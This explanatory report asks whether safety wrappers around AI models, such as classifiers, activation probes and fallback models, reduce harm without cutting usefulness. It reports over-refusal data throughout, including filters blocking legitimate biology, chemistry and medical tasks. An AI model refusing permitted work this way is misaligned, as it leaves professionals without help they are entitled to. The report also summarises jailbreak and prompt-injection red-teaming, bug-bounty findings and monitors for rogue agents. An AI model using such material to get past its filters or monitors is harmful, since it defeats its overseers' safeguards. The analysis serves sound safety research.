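# Can a Wrapper Around an AI Model Make It Safer Without Making It Weaker?

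## What a wrapper is and how its cost is counted

A large language model is a program that produces text based on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers almost always surround the model with other software, such as a smaller model that screens requests, a routine that makes the model review its own answer, or a program that stops it from deleting a file until a person approves. A wrapper is any such component that changes what the whole system does without changing the weights. The model inside the wrapper, with its weights fixed, is the base model. Many wrappers are meant to make the system safer, and a common complaint is that they also make it less useful.

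*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety wrapper, which it calls a guardrail, as a function G applied to a model's answer. A model M receives a prompt x and produces an answer y, and the user receives y′ = G(y). This notation covers only wrappers that act on finished answers, while others act on the prompt or on the actions a model tries to take. None of these wrappers changes the model itself, so anyone who controls the system can switch the wrapper off, run the same tasks again and compare the results.

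Safety training has no such switch, because it changes the model's weights. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's survey of practice among the large AI developers, describes two families of methods that do this. One removes dangerous knowledge, for instance by taking certain documents out of the training data. The other shapes behaviour by training on examples of refusals or by using people's ratings of answers as a training signal. Detection systems and access controls are added around the finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between methods for developing safer models and monitoring or control at the time of use.

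From the outside, a trained refusal and a filter's block can look identical. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks, distinguishes them by the fixed messages that providers' filters return. On a set of legitimate tasks given to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% and the model itself refused only 4%. The second figure probably understates the model's caution, because the model had no chance to refuse tasks the filter had already blocked.

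The main kinds of wrapper are these:

- A filter reads prompts or answers and blocks some of them. It is usually a smaller model called a classifier. Some systems pass a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, and this is a fallback.
- A permission gate allows or denies each action that an agent proposes, an agent being a model that acts through software tools.
- A scaffold is code that organises a model's work by splitting tasks, calling tools or adding review steps.
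- A deliberation loop is a scaffold in which a model reasons longer, or reviews its own or another model's answer, before anyone uses it.
- An ensemble combines the outputs of several models by a rule, such as a majority vote.
- A checker tests an output against a stated rule. A sound checker never passes anything that breaks the rule.

People commonly test wrappers against two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material an agent reads, such as a web page, to redirect the agent.

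### Four meanings of "weaker"

People who complain that a safeguard weakens a model can mean different things. Sometimes they mean that the model no longer gives dangerous help, which is a lost capability but also the purpose of the safeguard. If that loss counted as weakening the model, every safeguard that worked would weaken the model by definition.

Refusing legitimate work is a separate problem. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which a classifier blocked a user's request for a study roadmap for synthetic biology.

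The system may also complete the task but give a worse answer, because a weaker fallback model wrote it or a guardrail removed something useful from it. Kumar and colleagues measure this loss as the expected difference in usefulness between the raw answer y and the delivered answer y′.

A wrapper also adds overhead, meaning extra computation, money or waiting time. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) timed small models that classify content for safety. They took 0.019 seconds on average without written-out reasoning. Unrestricted reasoning added 170.7% to that time, and reasoning limited to one sentence added 34.9%. Even the slowest version finishes in about a twentieth of a second, so a user would hardly notice the delay, but the extra computation would noticeably raise the bill for a company that runs it on every request.

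It is hard to separate dangerous help from legitimate work. One of the legitimate tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* asks for peptides that bind to a snake toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. Wintermute and colleagues took their legitimate tasks from published research, but they don't claim that an ideal agent should never refuse these tasks, and they leave each developer to decide how strict to be. Any measured cost therefore depends on which requests someone has decided are legitimate. That decision has to be made before the cost is measured and then kept fixed, because otherwise a developer can make any filter appear to have no cost by declaring that whatever it blocks was dangerous.

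### Where the term "alignment tax" comes from

Refused work, degraded work and overhead together make up the safety tax, also called the alignment tax. Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which he credited the idea to the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's page *aligning adds time* is about development time, and proposes that a careful project to build an advanced AI would take at least 50% longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less. LessWrong's entry *Alignment Tax* also counts extra computation and lower performance. It describes a scale from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, to the maximum tax, where making the system safe removes all of its usefulness.

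Researchers soon used the term for measured effects as well as forecasts. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used it for the drop in performance on other tasks that safety training can cause. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) had tested a fixed prompt that fits the definition of a wrapper. The prompt was written to make the model act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The researchers gave models of several sizes Python coding tests with and without it. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better.

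So the tax can be negative. The 2022 post *pop culture alignment research and taxes* discusses similar results from safety training, which Anthropic called "alignment bonuses", and raises a fair objection: the technique may have no tax because it provides no meaningful safety. The same objection could apply to any safeguard with a low tax. For example, a filter that never blocks anything has no false positives, but it also provides no protection.

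### The test, and why it fixes the budget

A wrapper makes a system safer without making it weaker if the wrapped system does less harm than the base model alone and does legitimate tasks at least as well, on the same budget. Requiring less harm rules out useless safeguards. The budget requirement is easier to overlook, and applying it can reverse a result.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 70% of a set of problems in one pass, and that a review loop raises this to 75% but triples the computation. The loop improves on the single pass. But if the base model would have solved 78% by using the same tripled computation to think longer, the loop is three points worse than that alternative. Both comparisons are legitimate. A customer who would never have paid for the longer thinking gets a stronger system by buying the loop, but someone deciding how to use a fixed amount of computation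 would get a better result from longer thinking.

The distinction matters a great deal for deliberation loops and ensembles, which work by using more computation, but hardly at all for a light filter, since a base model gains almost nothing from one per cent more computation.

### Thresholds, errors and rare harms

Most filters score how harmful a text looks and block it if the score is above a threshold that the developer picks. A false positive is a harmless request or action that the wrapper blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, because the filter then also blocks every text that scores between the new threshold and the old one, whether or not it is harmful. Raising the threshold does the opposite.

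*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) compares tools that detect malicious prompts. At a threshold of 0.9, one scanner had a recall (the share of harmful prompts it catches) of 0.638. The threshold chosen in the study raised recall to 0.868 and the false positive rate slightly, which was a good trade-off. No threshold gave a good trade-off for another scanner, because its scores for harmless prompts were spread across the whole range from 0 to 1.

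A better classifier helps in such a case because it separates the two groups of scores more clearly. *StepShield* (2026) compared monitors that watch for agents going rogue. A monitor that matched fixed patterns caught 86% of the rogue cases and raised false alarms on 78% of the harmless ones. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4%, with false alarms on 5.6%. It reduced both kinds of error, which changing a threshold cannot do.

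*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* proposes that any attempt to reduce the harm that gets through will necessarily degrade answers or make the system less usable. Kumar and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work for a company that sells one of the guardrails they tested. Their claim is right about moving a classifier's threshold, but it looks wrong about replacing one classifier with another, at least if only errors count. Their definition of usability also includes delay, so the claim could still hold if the better classifier is slower, as a language model is compared with a list of patterns. That is doubtful as a general rule, though, because *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four versions of one company's filter and finds that the production version was the most robust and needed the least computation.

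How often a filter's alarms are right depends on how common harm is as well as on the filter's error rates. In the *StepShield* test set, 8.1% of cases were rogue, and at that rate about 60% of the judge's alarms were correct, against 9% for the pattern matcher. If the same judge, with the same error rates, screened a million public requests of which ten were harmful, it would catch nine or ten of the harmful ones and block about 56,000 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in 5,900 would be correct. A filter against rare harms therefore needs a false positive rate far below the few per cent that seems acceptable on a test set.

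### What a false positive costs

The average loss per legitimate request is:

loss = chance of a false positive × (value of the blocked answer − value of its replacement) + overhead

The replacement might be a refusal, worth roughly nothing, or an answer from a fallback model.

Suppose a filter with a false positive rate of 0.05% catches 95% of harmful requests. Out of one million requests, ten of them harmful, it blocks about 500 harmless requests and nine or ten harmful ones. The average loss is still very small. If every blocked user gets a bare refusal, the loss is 0.05% of the value of the legitimate work. If blocked users instead get a fallback that keeps 80% of the value, the loss is 0.0005 × 0.2 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. In total that is the value of 100 ordinary answers, or between ten and eleven for each harmful request stopped. That loss is well worth accepting to prevent help with a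 biological weapon, but it may not be to prevent mild rudeness.

At error rates this low, the filter's overhead can easily exceed the loss from blocked answers. Suppose the filter adds 1% to the computing bill and an answer is worth ten times what it costs to compute. The overhead is then 0.1% of the answer's value, which is ten times the loss from blocked answers.

If all 500 false positives come from one profession that makes 1,000 of the million requests, the average loss over all users is still 0.01%, but the whole loss falls on that profession. Half of its requests are blocked. Its members lose 10% of the value of their work with the system if the fallback is good, and half of it if they get refusals.

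Biology comes close to being such a profession. Wintermute and colleagues ran 61 legitimate tasks through 16 combinations of a model and the agent software around it, and refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. They also ran 46 fictional requests that concealed a hazard, and the same systems refused between 1% and 62% of them. Nearly every system refused the legitimate tasks more often than the dangerous ones. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91 across the 16 systems, as one would expect if the systems differed mainly in how strict they were and hardly at all in how well they told dangerous requests from legitimate ones. The researchers wrote the dangerous requests to avoid obvious warning words, so this is a hard test, and the filters may do much better against someone who asks plainly. That would not help a biologist whose published, peer-reviewed method is refused because it contains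 the word "pathogen". Refusals are similarly uneven in medicine. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) recorded refusals on 17.4% of one set of medical exam questions and 99.4% of a set on rare diseases.

Losses are also concentrated in long tasks because, as Wintermute and colleagues point out, one refusal at any step can make an agent fail the whole task. If a filter checks each of 200 steps and wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, independently of one another, the chance of at least one block is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A chatbot's users wouldn't notice a 0.05% error rate, but an agent that can't recover from a block would fail nearly one in ten of these tasks.

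### Why a veto cannot add capability and a retry can

Some wrappers can only deliver the base model's answer or veto it. They cannot solve a problem that the base model failed on, so the wrapped system can at best match the base model's number of correct answers. A veto may still raise the average value of what people receive when a wrong answer is worse than none. It does this by turning some errors into abstentions, cases in which the system returns no answer because none passed its check.

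A wrapper that can query the model again does not have this limit. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a system in which an observer model evaluates the base model's proposed output and can filter it out, have it regenerated or redirect the conversation.

A little arithmetic shows what regeneration buys. Say that the base model is right with probability p on each attempt, and that a checker passes a right answer with probability c and a wrong one with probability w. If the system keeps trying until something passes, and the attempts are independent, the share of delivered answers that are right is:

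pc / (pc + (1 − p)w)

With p = 0.6, c = 0.9 and w = 0.2, this comes to 87%. Compare three systems built on that model:

| System | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Checker that can only veto | 54% | 8% | 38% |
| Checker that retries until an answer passes | 87% | 13% | 0% |

The veto made the system safer but weaker. Adding the retry made it safer and stronger than the base model, but less safe than with the veto alone, because each new attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass the checker. A sound checker (w = 0) would remove that risk, at least for errors that break its rule.

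All of the gain comes from the checker's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If it passes both equally often, c and w cancel and the result is p again, however many attempts the system makes. Retrying therefore rests on the hope that judging an answer is easier than producing one, which the Frontier Model Forum says is typically the case. The assumption that attempts are independent is shakier. A model that has misread a question will tend to misread it again, so real gains are smaller than the formula gives. Retries also add computation, since with these numbers the system makes an average of 1.6 attempts per request, plus the checks.

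*PrimeGuard* is a wrapper that does more than veto. It routes each request to a copy of the same model with instructions suited to that request. Its designers coined the term "guardrail tax" for the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness. On the largest models they tested, the share of safe responses rose from 61% to 97%, while the average helpfulness score rose from 4.17 to 4.29. The gain in helpfulness is small, and the routing uses extra computation, so an equal-compute comparison would have to give the unwrapped model that extra computation too.

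## A filter whose cost fell: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a filter called Constitutional Classifiers to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company has published the refusal rates of several versions and the computation they add. The early 2025 version added almost a quarter to the computation needed to run the model, while the January 2026 version added about 1%.

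### Training a classifier from a written list

The "constitution" is a plain-English list of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow or block. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) include one for chemical weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It lists explaining high-school chemistry as allowed and purifying restricted chemicals as forbidden.

To create the training data, the researchers then take a language model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests and prompt it to write questions about every item on the list, with both harmful and harmless answers. They create more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they add a fixed set of harmless questions from contractors. Finally, they fine-tune language models on the labelled text, training them further until they predict the labels well. When a new danger comes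 up, the researchers can add it to the list and generate more data without changing the model that the filter protects.

Adding the data generated from the allowed half of the list improved the classifiers' robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%. Examples of harmless text help a classifier catch harmful text because a classifier that can tell a chemistry lesson from a weapons recipe can use a lower threshold without blocking the lesson.

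The 2025 system had two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. After Claude wrote each token (a word or part of a word), the answer classifier estimated the chance that the whole answer would turn out harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. This let users read the answer as it appeared, without waiting for a final check.

### The 2025 version

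In a programme that paid people to break an early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a field. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Few people would keep using an assistant that refused so often, so Anthropic expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model.

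According to Anthropic's February 2025 announcement, the improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the computation. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, which is not statistically significant.

The classifiers affect chemists more than the average user. Sharma and colleagues ran them on 1,000 chemistry conversations from ordinary users. Claude itself refused 3.6% of these, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase in general traffic. On chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the false positive rate was 26.05%, against 1.50% on an easier chemistry test. Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives at the same level of robustness. So some false positives occur because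 small classifiers handle chemistry poorly, and these should become rarer as classifiers improve.

### The redesign, one step at a time

Further testing found weaknesses that came from judging the prompt and the answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, describes three changes that followed.

The researchers began by replacing the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with its prompt. Testers found serious vulnerabilities in it at less than half the previous rate. But it ran a larger model over every answer than the old system had, so the filter used about 50% more compute.

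To reduce compute, the researchers built a cascade, in which a smaller classifier reads everything and passes roughly 10% of traffic to a classifier about three times its size, which makes the decision. Because the smaller classifier can only escalate, not refuse, its false positives use some extra compute but don't affect the user. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Newer models and better engineering account for a factor of about three, because they reduced the compute the larger classifier needs, and the two-stage arrangement accounts for the remaining factor of roughly two.

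The largest saving came from linear probes. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which the model normally uses once and discards. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers. After token t, its estimate that the exchange is harmful is:

pₜ = σ(W · ψₜ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations from every layer at that point, W is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The function σ turns the raw score, W · ψₜ + b, into a probability.

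A probe in this plain form has two problems. A single odd word can produce a high score, so during training the researchers average the raw score over 16 consecutive tokens. The other problem is that each training example has one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them goes on to ask for something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers therefore weight the error at each token by

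wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score, the sum runs over all tokens s in the exchange, and τ is a constant that they set to 1. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless without penalty. A confident false alarm gets a lot of weight, as it should in a filter where one alarm ends the answer.

Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, which uses Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

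In the final system, a probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. The system then combines the two raw scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, the probe and a small classifier together did better than two separate classifiers, with less computation. The full system needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, and it flagged 0.05% of production traffic during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total overhead at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.

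| Version | Computation, relative to the last generation | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Vulnerabilities and queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate prompt and answer classifiers) | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 | 13 in 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 | 5 in 569,000 |
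| Final system with probes | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 | 1 in 198,000 |

Anthropic says refusals fell 87% from the original system, comparing the final rate of 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points. The table supports a smaller drop of about a third, because Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The last step of the redesign raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%. Computation fell much more than refusals did, by nearly 30-fold from the previous generation.

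### What 1,700 hours of testing showed

Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nobody got all eight answers at that level of detail.

One vulnerability is too few to rank the final system against the cascade. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one could easily be luck. At the previous generation's rate, the average would have been 3.7, which makes an improvement over that system more likely but still uncertain. The three newer versions combined give better evidence of improvement, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against the previous generation's 13 in 695,000. Even this comparison is rough, because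 Anthropic changed some of the questions and the payments between campaigns, and the filters protected different Claude models.

The absence of a universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Earlier, 3,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak of the prototype, but a public challenge on the improved system in 2025 ended with one, after five days in which nobody had passed all the levels. The 1,700 hours therefore show that the final system was hard and slow for skilled people to break in January 2026, but not that nobody will break it. Two proofs covered later in this report rule out a perfect filter under certain assumptions.

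### Can the safety tax fall on a few risky requests?

A standard worry about expensive safeguards is that a company which pays for them will lose customers to one that doesn't. The worry assumes that every request bears the cost. If a thorough check runs only where the danger is, the average can stay low even when the check itself is very expensive:

average overhead = s + q × C

Here s is the cost of screening a request, q is the share of requests that go on to the thorough check, and C is the cost of that check. Both costs are multiples of the cost of an ordinary answer. If screening is free, a check that costs 100 times as much as the answer and runs on one request in a thousand adds only 10% to the average cost per request.

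Anthropic's figures suggest that this works, but that screening is the hard part. In the cascade without probes, the first classifier ran on every request and used a third as much compute as the second, which ran on a tenth of requests. Measured in runs of the second classifier, the average request took 1/3 for screening and 1/10 for the thorough check, so screening used 77% of the total. The overhead shifted to the small share of escalated requests only when the probe reduced the screening compute, s, to almost zero.

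The probe flags those requests as risky, but hardly any of them are dangerous. If ten requests in a million are harmful, the probe escalates about 55,000 to catch at most ten. The cascade can tolerate that many false alarms as long as the screen uses little compute and misses very few harmful requests, because the second classifier only examines what the screen escalates. If the screen catches 95% of harmful requests, the whole cascade can catch at most 95%, however good the second classifier is.

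Google's experience is similar. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work led Google to deploy such probes on its Gemini models. In the paper's cascade, a probe decides the clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases, and a language model decides the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, although the error bars overlap, and it cost roughly a fiftieth as much. The researchers add that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

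When choosing thresholds, they also counted a false positive on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless question about computer security. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of short ordinary requests and 6.7% of short, harmless security questions. That is a sensible choice for a company with very many users, few of them security professionals, but it means that people whose jobs involve risky-looking requests are wrongly flagged more often. The same is probably true of Anthropic's filter, since *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

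*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports a less favourable result. Jev is a model that returns a probability instead of text. The researchers put it in front of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and followed 970 prompts through to the final answer. When Jev blocked prompts that scored 0.5 or more, the share of harmful prompts that got an answer fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. The harmless questions that Jev blocked included "What is suicide?" The result for harmless prompts is much worse than Anthropic's partly because the prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark built to provoke excessive refusals.

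Cognetti and Krishnamachari then tried a two-stage version. Jev blocked prompts with very high scores, passed those with low scores, and reviewed the model's answer when the score was in between. This version refused only 4.0% of harmless prompts but let through 5.6% of harmful ones. The researchers then retuned the simple one-stage filter to the same 4.0% refusal rate, a step many comparisons of this kind leave out, and it did better, letting through 4.6%. After they tuned the two-stage version just as carefully, it let through 3.9%, a gain of about five prompts out of 720. On prompts held back from the tuning, even this gain vanished. The best two-stage setting sent nothing to review, and both versions let through 2.8% of the harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of the harmless ones.

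The likely reason is that the second stage in this study had little to add. The reviewer was Jev again, and it read the answer without the prompt, a weakness that Anthropic's exchange classifier was built to remove. Of the 13 answers the reviewer blocked, six were harmless. Asking the same model again with less evidence mostly has the same effect as moving the threshold. A second stage is worth adding if it is more accurate than the screen or has information that the screen lacks. Anthropic's second stage has both advantages over a probe, so escalation helps there.

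### Probes against separate guard models

The low-compute screen depends on probes being nearly as good as a separate model, and outside evidence mostly suggests they are. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, compared small classifiers that read a 7-billion-parameter model's activations with separate guard models. They report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For hate speech, a simple linear probe reached 0.97, the same as a separate guard as large as the model itself, which doubled the computation. For made-up content in summaries, the probe reached 0.83 and the full-size guard 0.89. A small network attached to every layer reached 0.88 with under 1% extra computation. A separate guard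 of the same small size reached only 0.61, which shows how much small classifiers gain from reading the model's activations.

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, compared a probe's scores with published scores for guard models and got mixed results. The probe, on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, has 12.6 million parameters and ran in under a millisecond. The scores are F1, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of alarms that are right. The probe scored 83.5% on one benchmark, where the best guard model they list scored 81.9%, and 82.7% on another, where the best guard model scored 89.9%. They trained the probe on examples from the same benchmarks, which probably inflated its scores, and they didn't test it against jailbreaks.

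Probes can also fail badly on text unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, where a harmful request may be a few lines among hundreds of thousands of tokens. The standard linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, and it missed 99% of these attacks. A design that instead uses the score of the highest-scoring short stretch missed 3%. Training directly on long prompts also worked but was 22 times as expensive.

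A developer may also want a separate probe for every kind of harm. *GateWatch* (2026) points out that each probe then has to be small and fast enough to run beside many others, and tests a design with 1,000 of them at once. A thousand of the probes in the Gemma example would need 377 million operations per token, under 1% of what the 27-billion-parameter model itself uses, although storing their weights and moving the activations would add overhead. Probes are limited more by their need for access to the model's activations. A company that rents a model over the internet usually sees only text, so it has to pay for a separate guard.

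### What restrictions cost when they are in the weights

Safety training adds no computation when the model runs, but it wasn't enough for Anthropic's purpose. In the 2025 tests, Claude without classifiers blocked only 14% of the automated jailbreaks. Safety training can also make the model worse at unrelated work, a loss OpenAI called an "alignment tax" in 2022.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers further trained an open model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, then tested it on mathematics and science. They used two sets of refusals, one with a short, fixed thought and the other with long reasoning.

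| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful questions answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model very safe but erased everything it had gained from reasoning training. The reasoned refusals lowered its accuracy by seven points, and it still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions. In another model, LIMO, the reasoned refusals lowered accuracy on GPQA by eight points and slightly raised the rate of harmful answers, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

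Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable with this sequence of training. Later work suggests that much of the damage came from crude training data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning suffers more when the safety examples are less like the model's own writing. Rewriting the examples to resemble the model's output kept the safety gains. When the examples were short refusals, it also improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary training on the original text.

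Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, work on the training step itself. They count only lost reasoning performance as the safety tax. Each step of training changes the weights along a direction called a gradient. Let g be the gradient for safety and r the gradient for reasoning. If the two conflict, so that g · r is negative, a step towards safety makes reasoning worse. The method removes just the conflicting part:

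g′ = g − (min(0, g · r) / ‖r‖²) × r

When there is no conflict, g′ equals g. Otherwise, g′ is the closest direction to g that doesn't harm reasoning, at least for small steps. Combined with rewards for several separate aspects of safety, this method made models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters safer without reducing their general reasoning. So safety training doesn't inevitably weaken reasoning, but preventing that takes more work, including training on reasoning problems at the same time.

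Krishna and colleagues made the most direct comparison between changing a model's weights and adding a wrapper. They started from Zephyr-7B, which has no explicit safety training, and used the same human preference data in two ways. Fine-tuning the model reduced its score for harmful help by 93% and kept 90% of its performance on a general conversation benchmark. For the second system, they left the weights alone and trained a small add-on network to adjust the model's output, with a classifier that switches the network on only for prompts that look unsafe. This gave the same 93% reduction, kept 98% of the performance and added less than 2% to the computation. The safety tax is again concentrated on flagged prompts, this time as lower answer quality, and the system depends just as heavily on its classifier. A harmful prompt that the classifier misses reaches a model with no safety training,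 while one that gets past Anthropic's filter reaches a model with some training to refuse it.

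## One model with and without its filters: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters on several dangerous subjects. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights, but Anthropic lifted its cybersecurity filters and offered it only to a small group of companies that defend important software and infrastructure. If the two score differently on the same task, the cause must be either the filters or chance, so comparing them is close to a natural experiment on how much filters weaken a model.

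Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 falls short of a real experiment because the two versions have different users, so we can learn little about the filters from their usage records. Outsiders also couldn't buy Mythos 5, so the comparisons of the two on the same tasks come from Anthropic. Independent testers had only Fable, which they could score with and without its fallback answers, and before and after Anthropic changed a filter.

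### Where a blocked request goes

The filters use a probe backed by a classifier, like those in the previous section, but they cover far more topics. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Fable's filters cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, the engineering of frontier language models, and distillation, which here means collecting Claude's answers in bulk to train a rival model.

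When a filter fires in one of Claude's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, answers instead, and the app notifies the user. By default, developers who reach Fable through the API, the interface that lets their own software call the model, get a refusal with a reason attached instead of a fallback answer, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. They can turn fallback on.

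The fallback also limits what an attacker gains, because someone whose hacking request goes to Opus 4.8 gets only what was already on sale before Fable's release. Opus 4.8 is much weaker at hacking than Mythos 5. In a test that asks for working exploits of known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak of the filters in about 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one within days.

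Anthropic deliberately accepted many false positives. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a range of cybersecurity requests from harmless through ambiguous to harmful. A request to find a security hole is ambiguous, because both defenders and attackers need to find them. Anthropic wants the filter to block everything ambiguous or harmful, but sets it to block requests that are probably harmless too. It calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and made the margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model. The margin catches harmful requests that look milder than they are. It also limits the harm from small jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a request slightly past the filter's boundary only reaches material that is probably harmless.

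In Anthropic's early data, under 5% of sessions had a fallback. The filter in the previous section flagged 0.05% of traffic, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because one session can hold many exchanges. If a session had 20 exchanges, a filter that flagged 0.05% of them independently would interrupt about 1% of sessions. On that assumption, Fable's filters may have intervened up to five times as often. Some of the sessions with fallbacks involved people the filters were right to stop, but probably not many, because such people are rare.

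### The same tasks with and without filters

Anthropic published scores for both versions on four tests of coding and computer use. Fable's scores include any answers from the fallback.

| Test | Filters lifted (Mythos 5) | Filters on (Fable 5) | Fallback model alone (Opus 4.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (hard software fixes) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (easier software fixes) | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
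| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

The filters lowered the score by half a point or less on three of the tests and by 3.7 points on Terminal-Bench. In 20.9% of Fable's Terminal-Bench attempts, a filter fired and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task.

The filters lowered Mythos's score by 3.7 points, which is about 70% of its 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.8. If the whole loss came from the diverted fifth of attempts, the success rate in those attempts was about 18 points lower than it would have been without filters (3.7 / 0.209), a much larger gap than the 5.3 points between the models on the whole test. Luck may explain part of this, because the difference between two sets of 445 attempts has a standard error of up to 2.3 points. But there are also reasons to expect a large loss, since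 the filters pick out tasks that resemble hacking, where Mythos's lead over Opus is widest, and Opus has to take over a job that another model has half finished.

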